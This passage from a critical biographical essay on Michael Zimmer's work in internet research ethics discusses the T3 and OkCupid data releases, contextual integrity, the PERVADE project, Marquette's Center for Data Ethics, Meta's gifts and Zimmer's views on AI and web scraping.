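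The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* shows how the gaps arise. Under the federal definition, information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. Websites log nearly everything their visitors do. A researcher can therefore argue that nobody online can reasonably expect to go unobserved. On this reading, less information qualifies for protection as companies track people more.

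Buchanan and Zimmer reply that users often do not understand how much sites record. This is true, but the definition depends on what people can *reasonably* expect, and a review board could decide that an uninformed expectation is unreasonable. Their reply is more convincing as an argument for changing the definition than as an interpretation of it.

Anonymity and consent raise similar problems. Researchers have re-identified people in supposedly anonymous datasets by matching details such as postcodes or film ratings, which few people would once have considered identifying, with other data. As for consent, in 2014 Facebook and academic researchers reported that they had altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds. They first defended this by citing Facebook's terms, but the data policy in force during the experiment did not mention research.

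The entry also covers a rival proposal from Katherine Carpenter and David Dittrich, who want review boards to ask whether a project could harm people, including people the researcher never deals with, instead of whether it has human subjects. This would bring much internet research back under review. But it would not answer Zimmer's objection to the T3 dataset, because he thought that project wronged students it had not harmed.

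For a descriptive article, the entry is noticeably partial to its authors' views, and it cites Zimmer's own papers in support of a contextual approach. But Buchanan and Zimmer also report that most people in the field in America agree that researchers don't need individual consent to use publicly available data, such as public tweets. Zimmer's position on consent was therefore a minority one, at least as a rule for everyday practice.

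### The OkCupid release

A much cruder case than T3 arose in May 2016, when Emil Kirkegaard, a graduate student at Aarhus University in Denmark, and his colleagues published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid. According to Zimmer (2018), they created an OkCupid profile to get access and ran a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages, between November 2014 and March 2015. It collected usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientations and answers to the site's 2,600 most popular questions, including questions about drug use, infidelity and whether a person liked to be tied up during sex. Kirkegaard posted the file on an open research platform and submitted a draft paper about it to a journal he ran.

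When someone asked Emil Kirkegaard on Twitter whether he had tried to anonymise the OkCupid data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." The same defence appeared in the draft paper, along with the claim that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form". He had left the usernames in so that other researchers could collect what the scraper had missed, such as height and photographs. Zimmer found no sign that Kirkegaard had sought permission from OkCupid, its users or his university's ethics board.

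Zimmer responded in *Wired* on 14 May with an essay, *OkCupid Study Reveals the Perils of Big-Data Science*. In *Wired Editorial*, published on his own site, Zimmer (2016) called the defence "an all-too-familiar refrain" and restored a passage the magazine had cut, which listed the bodies whose guidelines he and his colleagues had helped to shape, from AoIR to the American Psychological Association. *Wired* had also declined the title he wanted, about "social justice warriors" fighting for OkCupid's users. In an interview about the release with the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM (2017), he said that users often don't fully understand what they are signing up for.

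Kirkegaard's defence was stronger than Kaufman's in one respect, because far more people could join OkCupid than could get a Harvard account, so outsiders could easily see the profiles. It was weaker in every other respect, since he had taken almost none of the Harvard team's precautions. Annette Markham, another scholar of internet research ethics, called Zimmer's reply thoughtful. But in *OKCupid data release fiasco*, Markham (2016) drew the wider lesson that researchers needed a different kind of ethics education.

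### Nine steps and one case

Zimmer returned to OkCupid in *Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics*, published in *Social Media + Society* in 2018. The article deals with gaps in how researchers and review boards think about privacy, anonymity, consent and harm. It ends by proposing contextual integrity as a "useful heuristic" for deciding what to do (Zimmer, 2018, *New article*). The heuristic consists of nine steps that Nissenbaum devised for judging any new practice. The OkCupid release fits these steps as follows.

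1. Describe the practice as a flow of information. A program copied profiles from a dating site into a file that anyone could download.
2. Identify the context, in familiar and fairly broad terms. Here it is online dating.
3. Name the subjects, senders and recipients. Members had been sending information about themselves to other members. Now Kirkegaard was sending it to the world.
4. Identify the transmission principles. Members show themselves to people who are also looking for a partner, and can look at those people in return. The file carried no such condition.
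5. Set out the existing norms and find where the practice departs from them. Members expect strangers to browse their profiles, but not to copy 70,000 of them and keep them for good.
6. Make a first judgement. The recipients and the terms have both changed, which is a red flag.
7. Weigh the moral and political effects, such as harm, loss of freedom and unfairness. Usernames stood next to answers about drugs and sex, so anyone who recognised a username could learn things that might cost its owner a job or a marriage.
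8. Ask what those effects mean for the purposes of this particular context. Dating sites depend on people answering personal questions frankly, and they have less reason to do so if a stranger may publish the answers.
9. Decide. Zimmer concluded that the release brought no benefit to the users or to the site, damaged the community's values and could not be justified.

Much of the outcome depends on the list's second step, because someone who called the context "posting on a website" would find norms much closer to Kirkegaard's. The fifth step requires a statement of what members expect but gives no method for finding out, and nobody had surveyed OkCupid's members. The seventh step gives no scale for weighing one value against another. Zimmer wrote that in some cases the answer will be overwhelming and in others "further evaluation might be necessary".

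The eighth step worries me less in this case than it would in a better one.

It requires considering what a practice does for the context that the data came from, but very little social science does anything for the website it studies. Sociologists learned a lot about friendship from T3, which did nothing for Facebook's users as users. A researcher would want the value of the knowledge to count, presumably in the seventh step, but the steps don't specify how much.

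Critics have made a broader version of this complaint. *Trojan Horse*, an article on how judges would apply contextual integrity if it became a legal rule, cites James Rule's argument that the theory is ambiguous and does not yield determinate results. The legal scholar Neil Richards has called it a manipulable "theory of creepy". This is a more serious problem for a court, which has to decide similar cases the same way, than for a researcher planning a study. Zimmer does not promise determinate results either. He and the anthropologist Katharina Kinder-Kurlanda, who had visited the center in 2016, edited *Internet Research Ethics for the Social Age* (2017) and argued against blanket rules in its conclusion. A ban on quoting tweets, for example, would protect some users but ignore others who had written carefully for the public and wanted the credit. Still, if the steps depend so heavily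 on users' expectations, somebody has to find out what those expectations are.

### PERVADE

That was part of the purpose of PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research). Pervasive data are data that people generate about themselves through everyday use of digital services and devices, often without knowing that researchers use the data. The National Science Foundation awarded the project $3 million in August 2017, according to Data & Society (2017), one of the partners. Zimmer's CV lists the grant under 2018, but CPS-VO's *CHS*, a public record of the award, gives its period as 1 September 2017 to 31 August 2021. Zimmer announced the grant on his site in September 2017 and discussed it on Milwaukee radio in October.

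Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland led the project, which brought together seven researchers from six institutions. The others were Jessica Vitak, also of Maryland; Matthew Bietz of the University of California, Irvine; Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado; Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society; Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who had helped re-identify people from their film ratings; and Zimmer, whose share of the funding was $276,945. The team wanted to know how researchers, companies, regulators and users understand their obligations when research relies on such data (Zimmer, 2017, *New NSF Grant Project*). According to Data & Society, earlier work had stalled for lack of empirical knowledge.

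Zimmer led the part of the project on computational researchers, with Vitak and Metcalf. PERVADE's *Computing Research Communities* sets out a plan to analyse whether and how published papers discuss data ethics, and to check whether doctoral programmes in computing and data science require training in it. The analysis of papers extended his earlier work with Proferes on Twitter papers.

Most results came after he had left Milwaukee. Slides on the project, published by ERCIM, a European consortium for computing research, summarize its empirical studies as "participant awareness and expectations are paramount". This supports the contextual approach, which already assumed that expectations matter. In a 2021 article, Shilton, Moss and colleagues, including Zimmer, reviewed why the public distrusts research on pervasive data. They argued that informed consent is not enough, because people may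 not understand how researchers will use data that a device collects in the background. They said researchers should also be open about what they do, be accountable for it, and consider who has power over whom.

In a 2019 study, Zimmer and Edward Chapman, a Marquette student, examined institutional review boards (IRBs), which oversee research on human subjects, at 77 American institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only 25% felt prepared to evaluate projects that use big data, and 6% had adequate tools for it. Zimmer and Chapman also asked how each board would handle hypothetical projects. In one, researchers scrape readers' comments from newspaper websites to predict an election, keep usernames that might identify people, tell no one and break the newspapers' terms of service.

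| How the board would treat the project | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Not human subjects research | 28% |
| Exempt from the usual review | 18% |
| Expedited review | 21% |
| Review by the full board | 33% |

These answers are about a hypothetical case, and a real board would see a full application and could ask questions. Even so, the same project could go ahead without review at one university and need review by the full committee at another.

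## Computer science and data ethics at Marquette University, since 2019

In 2019 Zimmer moved across Milwaukee, from an information school to the computer science department at Marquette, a Jesuit university. He arrived as an associate professor and became a full professor in 2023, according to his CV, although the university's news site still listed him as an associate professor in September 2024. He has been the department's vice-chair since 2022. In an undated interview with Marquette Today, *Centering ethics in a data-driven world*, he called himself "a bit of an odd fit in computer science", though in a good way.

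The remark is fair, since none of his degrees is in computing. But the job suits an aim he has had since his dissertation, which argued for debating privacy while engineers are still making their choices. At Marquette he teaches future engineers before they reach that stage. His courses include the introductory "Data, Ethics and Society", "Professional Ethics in Computer & Data Science", and a graduate seminar on "Critical Algorithm Studies". He also co-directs the undergraduate major and the master's degree in data science, so he has some say in the rest of the curriculum.

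He has also studied how other universities handle this. One of his students, Marely Rivera, helped compare 788 data science programmes and more than 9,000 courses with the skills recommended by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computing. Such a comparison can identify missing courses but can't measure what students learn from the existing ones. In 2024 the National Science Foundation awarded $400,000 to Zimmer, Jessica Vitak and Casey Fiesler, all members of the PERVADE project on pervasive data, to develop teaching materials on the ethical use of such data.

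### The AoIR guidelines

Zimmer had co-chaired AoIR's ethics committee since 2016, and its new guidelines came out soon after his move. Franzke, Bechmann, Zimmer and the philosopher Charles Ess set out the third version in *Internet Research* (2019). In the message *IRE 3.0 guidelines now available*, Franzke, Ess and colleagues thanked AoIR's members for their part in a three-year process.

The third version supplements the guidelines of 2002 and 2012 and keeps their basic approach. According to AoIR, Ess described the first version as largely pragmatic and the second as closer to the practices and contexts of internet research. The third covers big data and AI. Under it, researchers should also think about ethics throughout a project and consider their own protection as well as that of the people they study. A hostile online group, for example, can target someone who studies it.

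Zimmer's two best-known cases show why researchers should consider ethics at each stage of a project. Much of the trouble with the Harvard data arose when they were released. Emil Kirkegaard could have analysed the OkCupid profiles and published only the totals. A researcher who considers ethics only before collecting data can easily miss a problem that arises only at publication.

The guidelines are not binding in themselves, so their influence depends on who adopts them. Zimmer told Marquette Today that universities and oversight bodies worldwide use training programmes that incorporate his work on ethical guidelines. This is his own account, and even wide use in training would not show that researchers had changed their practice.

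### The Center for Data Ethics

In February 2022 Marquette University (2022) announced a new Center for Data, Ethics, and Society in its college of arts and sciences. Zimmer has directed it from the start. It still had that name in September 2024 but is now the Center for Data Ethics.

In an early description, Marquette University grounded the center in the Jesuit mission of social justice and listed its concerns as biased algorithms, the uneven effects of automated decisions, surveillance, the growth of AI and corporate accountability. These concerns are broader than those of Zimmer's early work. In contextual integrity, fairness comes up mainly when someone evaluates a departure from existing norms. Zimmer now starts with fairness, asking who benefits from a system, who is harmed or left behind, and whose data it includes. A hiring algorithm, for example, could respect every applicant's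 privacy and still be unfair to some of them.

The center pays for student research and conference travel, helps bring ethics into courses across the university, and contributes to campus guidance on AI. One student it supported, Alec Romero, presented research on electronic monitoring and the use of personal data by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Marquette University's Center for Data Ethics also holds public events. On 21 November 2024 it co-hosted a symposium on AI ethics with the Northwestern Mutual Data Science Institute. The speakers included Fiesler and Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office. In October 2025 it brought Alex Hanna to a Milwaukee bookshop. Hanna co-wrote *The AI Con*, a book about how to fight what its subtitle calls "Big Tech's hype". The center advertised a lunch talk by Ben Green for 3 December 2026 about his book *Algorithmic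 Realism*, on whether algorithms can make society more just or only more efficient.

### Gifts from Facebook and Meta

Facebook gave Zimmer $100,000 in 2019 for "applied research ethics". In 2022 the company, by then called Meta, gave another $75,000 for the same purpose and for the new center. Both were unrestricted gifts, meaning the money was not tied to a particular project. Together they make up about 40% of the outside funding that Zimmer lists as his own share from 2019 on.

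Zimmer had been criticising Facebook for a decade. Besides the Zuckerberg Files and the paper on the Harvard data, he gave a conference paper in 2010 on "How Facebook Feigns Privacy" and wrote an opinion piece in 2011 on its "censorship problem". He continued after the first gift. In 2020 he won a small Marquette grant for more work on Zuckerberg's statements. From 2021 to 2023 he served on an academic committee that advised the news site Gizmodo on publishing the Facebook Papers, internal documents leaked by a former employee.

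So the money did not keep him silent. It could still have affected his choice of subjects, but that is much harder to check. In 2022 he organised an invitation-only workshop in Dublin with Meta and the Institute of International and European Affairs, on how researchers can collect data under data protection law. The center later described the event as a discussion at Meta's office with researchers, platforms and regulators. Meta had a direct interest in the subject, since it controls data that many researchers want. But a discussion of access without any company present would have had limited practical use.

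Both gifts are in his public CV, but only the first is in the selection of grants and gifts on his website's *Biography* page.

### Discerning AI

The center's main current programme, Discerning AI, takes its method from Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits. In that tradition, discernment is a deliberate way of reflecting on decisions when the right course is unclear. Zimmer had already explored the idea in a 2024 keynote in Delft, "Data Ethics Through Discernment? A Possible Approach to Ethics of AI". He gave it at the final event of SPATIAL, a European project on accountable AI and security that he had advised on ethics since 2021.

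Marquette University's *Discerning AI Community of Practice* describes a continuing group of staff, students and people from outside the university. Unlike a committee, the group does not have to produce a single report. Its members ask when and for what human ends people should use AI, who benefits, who might be harmed, and what values a decision reflects. A lecturer deciding whether students may use a chatbot would therefore start with the purpose of the assignment. If students are supposed to learn to build an argument, a chatbot that builds it for them defeats that purpose, but using it to check the format of a bibliography might be harmless.

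This attention to purposes is close to contextual integrity. But contextual integrity has set steps, so two people who disagree can at least find where they differ. Discernment has no set steps or predetermined answers. This leaves room for questions that have little to do with information, such as what a student loses by not writing an essay, but it also makes it harder to tell when someone has discerned badly.

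The university's research office funded the first year. The proposal, *Discerning AI*, outlines plans for workshops, reading groups, a student forum and a community event. Possible results included teaching modules, an undergraduate minor, a professional certificate and an early design for an interactive website, Discerning.ai. The organisers modelled the website on MIT's Moral Machine, which asks visitors to choose between outcomes in scenarios where a self-driving car must harm someone. The Moral Machine is an odd model for a method that values slow reflection, because it presents two fixed choices and counts the votes.

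The proposal also promised to treat students and community members as co-creators, but the 25 participants in the center's three listening sessions in summer 2026 were all faculty and staff. They discussed ethical judgement, the formation of students and better coordination across campus. Students and outsiders can still join. The programme is part of a year of university events on AI in 2026–27, inspired by Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, according to Marquette University's *About the "What Are We Building?" AI Discernment Series*.

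### Health data and prediction

Zimmer's own studies of AI have mostly concerned health. The project most directly linked to his earlier work is on algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of suicide. REU@MU's *Ethical and Privacy Concerns with Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithms*, an outline of the project by the organisers of a summer research programme for undergraduates, gives the reasons for trying such algorithms. More than 40,000 people die by suicide in the United States each year, the rate had risen by more than a quarter since 1999, and fifty years of research had found no robust predictors. REU@MU's *Understanding the Ethical and Privacy Concerns with Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithms* adds that many of those who die have seen a health care provider in the month before, so a warning during that visit might save some of them.

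Existing algorithms for predicting suicide risk used only electronic health records. Adding publicly available information about a patient's finances, legal troubles, life events and social background might improve the predictions. In *Privacy concerns with using public data for suicide risk prediction algorithms* (2021), Zimmer and Sarah Logan, a student at the University of Rochester, surveyed public opinion on whether this would be appropriate.

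"But the data is already public" is a much better argument here than it was for T3 or OkCupid, because the purpose is to keep the patient alive, but the objection from contextual integrity still applies. Eviction records are public so that people can see what courts do. If a hospital feeds one into a risk score, the record has a new recipient and use, and a patient who came in about a sore back may not expect her doctor to know about her eviction. If she did expect it, she might avoid the clinic, which would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth this depends on its size, which an opinion survey cannot determine. Zimmer returned to the subject in a 2024 conference paper that applied contextual integrity to the use of "derogatory data" in these algorithms.

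The pandemic raised a similar conflict between health and privacy. In 2020 Zimmer and Vitak published an article applying contextual integrity to the long-term risks of Covid surveillance. Zimmer and Eszter Hargittai, who had been among the first to doubt the anonymity of the Harvard data, also studied Americans' willingness to use a tracking app. At the same time, Zimmer sat on the Marquette committee for the university's symptom-screening and tracing tool.

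The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Zimmer $18,689 in 2020 for research on public opinion about AI in public health. Zimmer, Zeno Franco of the Medical College of Wisconsin and Praveen Madiraju of Marquette ran focus groups with four communities and reported the results in 2021. Focus groups are too small to measure how common an opinion is, but they let people explain their reasons for an opinion about suicide prediction or a tracking app better than a survey does.

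He has since spoken about these subjects to people who review medical research. In 2023 he gave a talk on big data and AI in public health to the ethics center of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and in 2024 he spoke on AI in medical research at an IRB education retreat at New York's Icahn School of Medicine. His 2019 survey of review boards had shown a need for such talks.

### Views on AI

Zimmer gave his most considered public forecast about AI in a canvass of experts in summer 2020. The organisers asked whether, by 2030, most AI systems would follow ethical principles focused mainly on the public good. Of 602 respondents, 68% said no, according to Pew Research Center's *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm* (2021). The respondents were not a random sample, so the figure describes only them.

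Zimmer told Pew Research Center (2021) that market pressures would lead companies to keep deploying AI "with only a passing attentiveness to ethics". He saw that many were hiring "ethics officers", but he expected AI ethics to take more than ten years, comparing it with the time it had taken to create quality control and privacy officers.

The comparison with privacy officers may be too hopeful. Charlie Kaufman, a security architect at Dell EMC, told Pew Research Center that ethical guidelines would have little effect in 2030, "just as privacy principles have little effect today". If he is right, a company can create the post without changing much else. Alex Halavais, who had commented on the Harvard case in 2008, expected large technology companies to hire ethicists while the interests of users went "to the sidelines". In his answer, Zimmer explained why the work would be slow, but not what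 would make companies do it despite the market pressures he described.

Zimmer has made one recorded statement on extinction risk, in Marquette Today's *The good, the bad and the promising aspects of artificial intelligence* (2023), where he called the idea that AI might take over the world and humans might face extinction "far from a real concern". He was concerned instead about lost jobs, the use of people's social media posts to train AI, and biased decisions that are hard to examine.

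Earlier in that interview, Zimmer said that tools such as ChatGPT were "narrow" AI, limited to a pre-defined range of functions, and that general intelligence was still far away. This description fitted Amazon's Alexa, his other example, better than ChatGPT, which even in 2023 could draft a contract, explain a poem and write a program without being designed separately for each task. His three concerns do not depend on the description, however, because a biased loan decision does the same damage whether the system is narrow or general.

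A year later he was still cautious. "I argue for moving slowly," he said in Marquette Today's *Artificial intelligence and what it means for the classroom* (2024). He saw benefits in diagnosis, drug discovery and routine work, but also widespread job losses, misinformation and students who rely on AI instead of thinking. He preferred Apple's approach of small improvements over claims that AI would change the world, and he predicted that in 10 to 20 years people would look back on 2024 as mostly hype. He did not say who should slow down or how, and his answer to Pew suggests that companies would not do so by choice.

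### Consent and web scraping

Zimmer joined the research ethics committee of SIGCHI, ACM's group for human-computer interaction, in 2021, and ACM's Committee on Professional Ethics in 2025. He still co-chairs AoIR's ethics committee. In 2025 he, Fiesler and Vitak started "Ask an HCI Research Ethicist", a column for SIGCHI's members.

Their second column, "The Ethics of Consent", was about r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich had posted AI-written comments there without telling the members, to test how persuasive AI could be. Zimmer and Fiesler had already published, with Nicholas Proferes and others, an overview of Reddit research in 2021 and a review of its ethics, *Remember the Human*, in 2024.

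The Zurich experiment is a clearer case for consent than most in Zimmer's career. The Zurich team tried to change what people thought, whereas the Harvard team copied what students had already written. The members had invited argument, but they had reason to assume it came from other people. In terms of contextual integrity, the researchers changed the sender without telling the recipient. They could have recruited volunteers who agreed to read arguments from people and machines without knowing which was which. That would have answered the usual defence of such secrecy, which is that warning the members beforehand might have spoiled the test.

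Collecting data without interacting with anyone raises different questions. *Web scraping for research*, a 2025 article Zimmer wrote with M. A. Brown and four others for *Big Data & Society*, divides them into legal, ethical, institutional and scientific considerations. Separating these is useful because they can conflict. Kirkegaard's release would have been wrong even if OkCupid had allowed scraping, but a study of how a platform treats its users might break the platform's terms of service without harming anyone. A university may still refuse to support such a study, and a scraper that misses private or deleted posts may produce a poor sample. Zimmer, Fiesler and Vitak wrote about the conflict between ethics and terms of service in a 2026 column.

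Zimmer's advice to people on scraping is consistent with his attack on the OkCupid release, because he objected there to where the data went and on what terms. He had long supported researchers' access to platforms. In 2018 he co-signed an essay arguing that Facebook had hurt "real research" by restricting access to its data, and his center belongs to the Coalition for Independent Technology Research. Access and privacy are still in tension, however. In their current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Zimmer and Elizabeth Buchanan ask how Europe's newer laws on data and platforms will affect the balance between the two, and leave the question open.
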